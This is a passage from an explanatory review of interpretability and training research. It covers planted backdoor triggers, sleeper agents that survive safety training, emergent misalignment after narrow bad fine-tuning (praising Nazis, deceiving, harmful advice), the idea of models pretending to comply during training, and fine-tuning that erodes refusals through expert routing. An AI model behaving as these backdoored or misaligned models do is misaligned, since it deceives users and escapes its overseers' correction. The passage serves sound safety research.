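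In a further experiment, Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text that didn't contain the triggers. At layer 15, these autoencoders had ordinary features that could switch the model to French or German more than 90 percent of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activity with the autoencoders' reconstructions of it, the French trigger worked only 16 percent of the time and the German one never did. The trigger signal evidently depended on something these autoencoders had not learned to represent. At layer 26, reconstructions from some of the autoencoders preserved the switch 75 percent of the time for French and 92 percent for German. The signal may therefore move gradually into more ordinary features between these layers. The evidence is indirect, because a generally poor reconstruction could also lose the signal.

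The autoencoders tended to miss rare features, as in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. Adding more triggered text to the autoencoders' training data raised the best F1 for French at layer 26 from 0.30 to 0.87. Someone examining a model for an unknown trigger couldn't add such text, and searching the middle layers for French-like activity would also have failed.

### Whether planted behavior survives later training

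If ordinary text rarely activates the part of a network that recognizes the trigger, training on ordinary text should leave that part mostly unchanged. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to misbehave when a trigger was present. The models still misbehaved on the trigger after several kinds of safety training, including imitation of helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior.

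Other researchers then built similar models and often found that ordinary fine-tuning did remove the behavior. Many of these models were smaller or had received less trigger training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) reports a closer replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights. Five versions learned to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a trigger was present. The researchers then tried to remove the behavior by fine-tuning without the trigger, either on helpful, harmless answers written by another model or on pirate-style answers to the same kind of questions.

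Training on helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from one version and failed on the other four. Pirate training removed it from three versions and mostly removed it from a fourth, but did not permanently remove it from the fifth, an 8-billion-weight model. Three more models, built by other people, lost the behavior after training on helpful answers. The outcome depended on the base model and on details of the original training, and some of these effects were the opposite of those found in 2024. The replication used different base models and may have used a different training algorithm, so it doesn't show that the original findings were wrong.

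The hostile sentence came back when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates, so pirate training had not erased the behavior. In some runs with helpful answers, the behavior disappeared early in training and returned later, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Removing the behavior also lowered the models' performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

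### How a behavior can disappear and come back

Training can suppress a planted reply without changing the mechanism that produces it. Suppose a model scores several possible replies and gives the highest-scoring one. The ordinary reply scores 3 whether or not the trigger is present, while the planted reply scores 5 with the trigger and 0 without it. Training on ordinary replies then corrects little, because they already win by a wide margin whenever the trigger is absent.

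Pirate training teaches the model a new kind of reply. If the habit carries over to every prompt, a pirate reply might score 6 with or without the trigger. The model then stops giving the planted reply, although that reply still scores 5. If the developer trains the pirate habit away, the pirate reply's score falls back to 0 and the model gives the planted reply again when the trigger appears.

| Stage of training | Ordinary reply | Pirate reply | Planted reply | Reply to a triggered prompt |
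|---|---|---|---|---|
| After planting | 3 | 0 | 5 | Planted |
| After pirate training | 3 | 6 | 5 | Pirate |
| After removing the pirate habit | 3 | 0 | 5 | Planted |

In this picture, pirate training affects the behavior by changing the shared part that produces replies, and it leaves the part that recognizes the trigger intact. The researchers who ran the replication similarly suggest that talking like a pirate generalizes to prompts with the trigger, but they didn't look inside the models to confirm it. The example also explains why training on helpful answers can fail to remove the hostile reply, even though such answers seem more relevant to it than pirate talk. A well-behaved model already gives helpful answers, so training on them changes it less.

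The planted behavior can therefore survive later training even if the model doesn't resist that training. The replication describes the 2024 result as some evidence that an AI could keep an undesirable goal by pretending to comply during training. A model with no such goal would also keep the behavior if later training sent almost no gradient to the weights that recognize the trigger. Adversarial training can avoid this problem only if its search finds prompts that elicit the behavior.

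Removal speed also depended strongly on the size of the training steps. In the 70-billion-weight models, pirate training removed the behavior in fewer than 32 steps at one step size, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that size. By the rules Luo and colleagues used, this pattern looks more like random drift than a steady push. But large steps also damaged the models' other abilities, so they may have disrupted the behavior in ways that neither rule describes.

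### Slow loss during ordinary training

A planted behavior can weaken even when the later training has nothing to do with it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training for at least 1,700 steps on ordinary text without the trigger, and the success rate slowly fell.

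Three versions of the model, trained on different mixtures of trigger examples and ordinary text, lost the behavior at different rates. One version lost it faster than another at first but retained more of it after 3,000 steps. Weight decay alone would shrink the unused weights by the same proportion in every version. The versions could still decline at different speeds if some had started with a larger margin between German and English, which a success rate near 100 percent would hide. But this wouldn't easily explain why the two curves crossed. Changes to shared weights, random drift and Adam's response to tiny gradients could all have contributed. Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about the cause because they had only three versions to compare.

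The models rarely switched language without the trigger, even when given a similar-looking phrase. Training on ordinary text, or selecting models by their performance on it, would therefore act only weakly on the part that recognizes the trigger, as the mutation accumulation account requires. But the loss was slow, and the experiment doesn't show that random changes caused it.

### Whether planted behaviors resemble natural ones

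All of this evidence comes from behaviors that researchers planted, which may be easier to find and separate than behaviors a model learns in the normal way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues report that how easily researchers can interpret models with planted behaviors depends strongly on how the models were trained. Models that acquire a behavior through fine-tuning after their main training may be unrealistically easy to interpret. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes other oddities in models with planted behaviors, including worse text prediction, less consistent preferences and poorer instruction following. If the extra training has disrupted a model more generally, the model may react to later training differently from an ordinary model.

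This objection applies only partly to the Gaperon models, because they learned their triggers during main training, along with everything else. It applies more to the sleeper-agent models, which learned the hostile reply in a separate stage of training where the trigger was common.

Other planted behaviors may also differ in how the model produces them. The Gaperon models could reuse their ability to write French, and the French trigger was easier to imitate by steering than the German one, since the models had been trained on much less German. A behavior unlike anything the model already does might need its own circuits to produce it. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also reuse existing circuits, and Kulumba and colleagues note that training on harmful triggers can also worsen behavior when the trigger is absent.

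A natural context is likely to differ most from a planted trigger in how the model recognizes it. A trigger is a fixed string with no ordinary meaning, so the model has to learn to recognize it from scratch and has almost no other use for what it learns. An emergency has no fixed wording, and to recognize that a colleague has collapsed, the office assistant needs features for people, illness and urgency, all of which are also active on routine messages about sick leave and deadlines. Training on routine messages would affect many of those features, but it would be less likely to affect whatever combines them into the judgment that someone's life is in danger. That combining step is the part of emergency conduct most similar to recognizing a trigger.

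## Narrow bad training that changes conduct everywhere

A planted trigger produces one fixed behavior, whereas a disposition such as honesty should affect behavior in many contexts, including some that never appeared in training. Researchers can therefore test whether a network stores a disposition in shared features by training it to behave badly on one narrow topic and checking whether its behavior changes on others. The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

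### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with a programming task, and the assistant returns insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code.

A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude garbled text, above 50 for coherence. Nadaf reports that 20 percent of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

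The most informative control kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version behaved well on the standard questions, as did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the flawed code without any bad intent, whereas unrequested flaws imply a malicious assistant.

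The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training on wrong answers about health, law, car repair and five other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, where the model saw no bad answers from others and only received a score that rewarded its own inaccurate answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

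The dot-product rule implies that training on code can change a model's medical advice only if its code and its medical advice depend on some of the same weights. Emergent misalignment is therefore strong evidence of sharing, but the shared weights could encode a disposition such as malice or a general ability to answer questions.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the shared part with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on activity from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 questions and listed the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that produced the most misconduct while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent.

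The strongest of the ten features, which the team called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on attempts to make a chatbot misbehave by giving it a character to play. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misconduct. Among the models the team examined, the change in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones.

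Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the many kinds of characters a language model learns to imitate during its original training, some of them malicious or sarcastic. In their account, such characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so strengthening the characters' features makes the bad training examples more probable and lowers the loss. But the same features affect everything else these characters would say. One observation that fits this account is that reasoning models (which write out their thinking before they answer) sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after the team had rewarded them for insecure code.

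Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those fine-tuned on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. The models therefore seem to share several related dispositions across topics, not a single tendency toward evil.

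Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent characters. They had models from four families answer a questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent before fine-tuning and 48 percent after training on secure code. The consistency of each character's repeated answers also fell, by an average of 75 percent across the four families. But training on secure code reduced consistency by 60 percent, so most of this loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general.

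### Tracing the features to web text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They compared versions fine-tuned on harmful answers about medicine, law and security with versions fine-tuned on sound ones, then chose promising features by their descriptions. About a fifth of these could make a well-behaved model misaligned, while features chosen at random from the same list almost never did. The strongest was active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

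The models' training text isn't public, so the researchers searched a million web documents from an open collection for those that most activated the effective features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

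Vetter and colleagues suggest that either the question-and-answer structure or the phrasing of model-written text made the difference. Another experiment supports the first explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. Perhaps training on stories about villains mainly teaches a model to tell such stories, whereas training on bad answers changes how the assistant itself behaves.

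### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

In principle, a model could learn to give bad medical advice and stay well behaved on every other subject. Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that this narrow solution exists but is much harder to learn than the general one, in which the model behaves badly on other subjects too. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team compared the two solutions by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how far a solution lowers the training loss for a given size of change to the model, and stability is how well it keeps the loss low when disturbed.

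A small example shows how a general solution can be more efficient than a narrow one. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad medical answers is 3g + m, where the weight g affects answers on every subject and m affects only medical ones. Both weights start at zero, and the bad training examples set a target of 1. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its coefficient, so it stops at g = 0.3 and m = 0.1. On any other subject, the tendency is 3g plus that subject's own weight, so it rises to 0.9 even though the training included no examples from that subject. The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 1, fits the medical data equally well but requires a weight change about three times as long (1 compared with 0.32).

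The medical examples don't favor the narrow solution, but good answers on another subject do. If the developer adds ordinary chat examples, where the tendency is 3g + n and the target is zero, gradient descent stops at about g = 0.16, m = 0.53 and n = −0.47.

| Solution | Shared weight g | Medicine | Chat | A third subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from bad medical answers | 0.30 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
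| Learned from bad medical answers and good chat | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding good chat examples to the training data makes the model's chat harmless, but much of this comes from the private weight n, which masks the change in g. On a third subject with no examples of its own, about half of the bad tendency remains.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and tried to limit the effect on other subjects by varying only the learning-rate schedule. No schedule produced a model that learned the financial data as well as the others did but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the bad data, the worse it behaved on other subjects.

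### Directions present before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning draws on a disposition the model already has, researchers should be able to find that disposition before any bad training. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since only the description changed, any difference in the model's activity had to come from it.

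Nadaf summarized these differences for each subject (code, medicine, finance and extreme sports) as a set of four directions in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The sets for different subjects overlapped by an average of 0.513, where identical sets would score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Corresponding sets for writing style overlapped even more across subjects, but only about 18 percent of the shared persona directions lay within the shared style directions.

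Removing the persona directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to 0.0 percent. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. In the opposite test, Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model, before any bad training. Misaligned answers rose with the strength of the addition, reaching 45.4 percent, while adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. The two tests are strong evidence that the bad training worked through something already present in the model.

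The effect depended heavily on when and how Nadaf intervened. Removing the directions from the activity of an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36 percent of the misconduct. Keeping the weight updates from following the directions during fine-tuning, while leaving the activity alone, hardly changed the rate of misaligned answers. It may therefore be hard to tell from the activity that expresses a disposition which weights training changed to install it.

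Nadaf also measured how strongly different kinds of text are coupled to broad misconduct. The measure is the cosine, in weight space, between the first training step on a given text and the direction that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| First training step based on | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code, with its link to the requests destroyed | 0.0316 |
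| A random direction | 0.0000029 |

A cosine of 0.02 is thousands of times as large as the value for a random direction. Every kind of real text that Nadaf tested moved the model toward misaligned answers, and ordinary chat did so slightly more than insecure code, so most of the coupling is unrelated to whether the text is bad. Intent had a much smaller effect, since the first step on insecure code pushed the model only about 7 percent harder toward those answers than the first step on the educational version did. These figures describe only the start of training. The total weight changes in finished misaligned models were only one-seventh to one-fifth as strongly coupled to misaligned answers as the first step on insecure code.

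One researcher did this work on one model, and it has other weaknesses. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the subject it was trained on, so the procedure may have removed the ability to represent any bad character, not only the route from narrow to broad misconduct. The difference between insecure and educational code also did not appear in the models' answers. The judge model rated 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers as misaligned for versions trained on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the educational version.

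Different kinds of bad training also seem to work through some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter model, each on bad advice about one topic: medicine, finance or extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model's activity toward the pattern for misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, but three random sets of five would almost never share even one.

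Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for the medical copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. But they measured this on only nine questions, and their main check on other abilities was 30 elementary mathematics questions. The experiment is good evidence that bad conduct on different subjects relies on shared heads, but it doesn't show how much good conduct also depends on them.

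### How unevenly the misconduct spreads

Narrow bad training changes some kinds of conduct much more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misconduct spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its activity on each of 822 prompts was from its average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harm. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They calculated this correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

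Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a wholesale switch to an evil character. When they simply instructed models to act evil, distance had no consistent relationship with harm. Training data written as requests for advice also produced much more misalignment than data with the same content written as code.

The directions that separate misaligned from aligned activity also differed between models. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the direction after medical training had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction after financial training, but −0.04 with the direction after insecure-code training. Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent.

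Nadaf found that code shares persona directions with other subjects, which seems to conflict with this result. However, Nadaf compared descriptions of a speaker within a single unmodified model, whereas Li and colleagues compared models after different training. A model trained on code also picks up other habits, such as answering in code, which could change the direction researchers extract from it.

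Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how training affects eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each kind of misconduct, they calculated

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

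so a rise from 0.50 to 0.75 scores 0.5. The average over all kinds and datasets was 0.565 for the most affected model and 0.001 for the least. The most affected model also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misconduct may be ordinary error. The least affected has an unusual design in which the fine-tuning method left part of most layers unchanged, and this may explain its resistance.

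Deception generally rose the most, even in a model that otherwise changed little. Help with weapons rose the least, averaging at most 0.176 in any model. Of the eight kinds, this is probably the closest to a rare, high-stakes context, so conduct in such contexts may be less tied to everyday conduct. Safety training aimed at weapons requests may also have made this conduct harder to change.

### Misconduct that appears only with a cue

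Training can also confine misconduct to prompts that resemble the bad examples. Betley and colleagues found one such case in their original work, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports many more. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and good chat. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When it was instructed to write its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0 percent. With the same instruction, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time.

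A topic can also be a cue. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt presented the question as material for a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect. A legitimate purpose in the training requests may therefore partly confine the misconduct to class-related prompts instead of preventing it.

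Developers sometimes create a cue on purpose, with a method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad training example and leave it out when the model is in use. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that models with seven billion weights trained this way gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time without the instruction and 48.1 percent of the time with it.

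Less obvious prompts can also bring the misconduct back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When later told never to adopt one, the model still often identified itself as Hitler if the question used the answer format from training. Kwon and colleagues found that prompts are more likely to draw misaligned answers when they produce internal activity similar to that of the bad training examples. In the seven-billion-weight models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a prompt's rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording.

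These cues are much looser than the fixed phrases that switch a model's language, so they may more closely resemble natural contexts such as emergencies.

### From coupling to selection

Training on common cases can change rare conduct without improving it, as in the three-weight model. The first step of training on ordinary chat pushed Nadaf's model toward misaligned answers. In one model that Costa and Vicente tested, fine-tuning on secure code lowered the average alignment score from 93.1 to 82.1. Narrow good training can also improve conduct broadly. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, and using a similar number of examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5 percent.

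In the study by Domingues and colleagues, models that behaved worse in visible tests also tended to behave worse elsewhere. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change across the eight kinds of misconduct. A developer choosing among these finished models would therefore have discarded most of the worst ones by discarding those with the highest rates.

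This correlation is less useful for choosing among models that already look good. The standard rate accounted for only 28 percent of the variation in deception, and models with the same rate differed most in their kinds of misconduct when that rate was low or moderate. Developers normally choose among such models, since they would reject one with obvious misconduct. The 104 models were also trained on deliberately bad datasets. Ordinary candidates for release probably vary much less on the visible tests, which would probably make the correlation weaker.

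A cue can make selection even less effective. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and a version trained only on good chat both do almost perfectly on the standard questions, so selecting on those questions gives no basis for preferring the second. Measuring internal activity may help. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

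Further training can change conduct that such selection misses. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41 percent, even with the coding cue present. The chat examples were not chosen to resemble the cue, so the improvement must have come through weights that ordinary chat also uses.

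## Networks built or trained to keep functions apart

In ordinary training, developers don't choose which functions share weights, and the result is often a mixture. They can impose a division by splitting a network into parts that run on different inputs, or by controlling which examples change which weights. The group-sparsity penalty in the parity experiments separated two skills only by destroying one of them, but other methods are meant to keep both.

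### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models replace each MLP block with a set of smaller blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router gives every expert a probability, and only the k experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer adds up their outputs in proportion to those probabilities:

output = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

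Some designs also include shared experts, which run on every token and should hold the knowledge that all text requires.

An expert gets no gradient from tokens it doesn't process. If the router chose one expert only when someone was in danger, training on letters and spreadsheets would not change that expert's weights, apart from any weight decay.

Developers normally train against such an arrangement. A router can end up choosing the same few experts for everything, so that the rest never learn. To prevent this, developers add a load-balancing penalty, which Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write as

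n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, equal use gives a penalty of 1. If three experts split the routine tokens and the fourth almost never runs, the penalty is about 1.33. Training therefore pushes the router to use the fourth expert for routine tokens too.

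### How much the experts share

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts divide the work by subject. They sorted multiple-choice exam questions into nine domains and listed the experts with the highest average routing probability for each. In three models, the lists for different domains had an overall Jaccard overlap of about 0.87, compared with 0.07 or less for random lists of the same length. One of the models had two shared experts, but the lists of its other experts overlapped just as much.

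The researchers recorded the routing at the last token of each question. Exam questions tend to end in similar ways, so this may have inflated the overlap. The researchers also found that the experts common to most domains mainly handled syntax and the structure of reasoning, while subject knowledge depended more on the other experts.

Experiments that remove experts also suggest that different subjects share them. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a standard model with 128 experts per layer, then kept only those it used most for a given subject. Accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points when a quarter of the experts remained and by 15 points when an eighth did. They found that experts in standard models specialize in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, which occur in text on every subject.

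He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, studied the 1.35 million neurons in the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE. For each of eight tests, they ranked the neurons by average squared gradient and kept the top half. The sets for any two tests shared 53.6 to 69.6 percent of their neurons. Two random halves would share about 50 percent, so the lower figures are close to chance.

| Tests compared | Neurons in common (%) |
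|---|---|
| Two tests of knowledge in Chinese | 69.6 |
| Two programming tests | 66.5 |
| Two mathematics tests | 65.3 |
| Arithmetic word problems and knowledge in English | 59.7 |
| Programming and knowledge in Chinese | 53.6 |
| Two random halves | 50.0 |

All eight tests still depended on some of the same neurons. About 4.9 percent of the neurons were in the top half for every test, 12 times as many as expected by chance, and removing them reduced every score to nearly zero.

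Removing 12 neurons chosen for their importance to arithmetic word problems lowered accuracy on those problems from 35.9 to 0.8 percent, while average accuracy on knowledge tests fell only from 59.8 to 56.7 percent. He and colleagues explain that removing the neurons weakened a general pattern in which attention heads focus on the start of the text, which helps keep long answers stable. The arithmetic problems require long answers, while the knowledge questions require a single choice, so the neurons may not be specialized for arithmetic. A researcher could similarly mistake general neurons for emergency-specific ones if the test for emergencies needed longer replies than the test for routine work.

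Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* that most of the active neurons, weights and experts served several of the 15 tasks they measured. The result for experts is weak evidence of sharing, though. The team added eight small experts to ordinary models and let each task use four, so the average expert would serve half of the tasks even if experts were chosen at random.

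In standard models, most functions are spread over many experts and depend on particular neurons within them, so separate experts don't amount to separate functions. When He and colleagues removed half the experts, choosing them separately for each kind of test, the average score fell from 43.3 to 26.4. When they removed half the neurons across all experts by the same measure, the average score was 43.4.

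Training can make the experts match subjects more closely. Wang, Bhagia and Min built a second model, EMO, that restricted all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. The router selected the pool, so the researchers didn't need subject labels. They also calculated the load-balancing penalty over many documents, which allowed different documents to use different pools. EMO's score on a subject fell by about 1 percentage point when a quarter of its experts were left, and by about 3 when an eighth were left. The full model matched the standard one on a broad knowledge test but did slightly worse on some others, such as arithmetic word problems (12.0 compared with 13.9 percent). The experiment shows that a small pool is enough for a subject, but other subjects may also depend on the same experts.

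### Refusals and the router

Harmful requests are a fairly rare context for most assistants, and some evidence suggests that a few experts strongly influence how mixture-of-experts models answer them. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song et al., 2025) cites two studies in which harmful requests consistently activated certain experts. Switching those experts off made the models much less safe, even though their weights hadn't changed.

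Training on common contexts can change rare-context behavior through the router. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,500 ordinary instructions. As training continued, the router's probabilities on harmful requests drifted further from their original values, and the models gave more unsafe answers. Training can therefore change how often a model uses an expert even if the expert's weights stay intact.

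To test a remedy under harsher conditions, the team fine-tuned OLMoE, a model with seven billion weights, on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Unsafe answers rose from 0 to 62 percent. When the team also penalized changes in routing on 100 harmful requests, the rate was 5 percent, and the model summarized almost as well. This supports the idea that changes in routing cause much of the harm, but the penalty required examples of the rare context.

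Refusal doesn't depend only on a few experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) suppressed refusals in three models and found that steering individual experts produced on average only 54 percent of the effect of steering the whole layer.

### Gradient routing

Instead of letting a router choose, developers can decide in advance where a network stores a certain kind of knowledge. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this by changing only the backward step of training. The network processes every example as usual, but a mask then limits which weights the example can change. In simplified form,

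Δθ = −η m ∇L

where m is 1 for weights that the example may change and 0 for the rest. Values in between, or below zero, are also possible.

In one test, the team trained a 28-million-weight model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to the model, used gradient routing to direct what it learned from key words in the forest stories into those neurons, and deleted them after training. They then briefly retrained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. The standard comparison is data filtering, which leaves the labeled stories out of training. When every forest story was labeled, removal by filtering best withstood retraining on forest stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more, but it also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers had routed.

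Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for the effect on unlabeled examples. Training on labeled examples builds features for the topic in the chosen neurons. Those features also respond to unlabeled examples of the topic and reduce the error on them, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. This only works if the chosen neurons run on unlabeled examples. The team also tried sending labeled forest stories to one expert and all other text to another. When some forest stories were unlabeled, deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions on forest stories, because the other expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabeled forest stories.

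The separation was less complete in a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on general text. After the researchers briefly trained the model on general text to repair it and retrained it on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on general text. The virology increase was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

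### Selective masking and removable modules

Deleting a region does damage partly because the rest of the network has learned to rely on it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) address this by reserving a few attention heads and neurons for the target topic. Labeled examples of the topic change only those reserved weights. On examples known to be about something else, they turn the reserved part off so that the other weights learn to work without it. Unlabeled examples train the whole network normally.

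They tested this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. At a given level of general performance, deleting the reserved weights removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles, or than filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, presumably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. General knowledge fell by as much as it would have with 5 or 6 percent less training computation. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, compared with 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge was suppressed after ordinary training.

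To measure absorption, the researchers trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of that number. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. Languages are probably an easy case, though, because English and Spanish share far fewer words than biology and medicine do.

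Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of four topics (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) its own small module alongside every MLP block. Text on a topic always updated that topic's module and updated the rest of the network half the time. Developers could then switch modules on or off in any combination. A single training run gave results close to those of five separate models trained on filtered data, with at most 10 percent more active weights in the MLP blocks.

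Roland and colleagues scored removal by the fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to predict a topic as well as the model does after removal, so a lower score means more thorough removal. With labels on only half of the data, their method scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The score is well above zero because much of what helps a model predict virology text, such as grammar and general science, also helps it predict text on other topics. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when two abilities overlap heavily.

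### Memorization sinks

The previous methods all need topic labels, but the method in *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) needs only a way to recognize when a document repeats. The researchers set aside 30 percent of the neurons in each MLP block as "sinks" and use each document's identity to switch on a fixed subset of them. The remaining neurons run on every document. After training, the researchers delete all the sinks.

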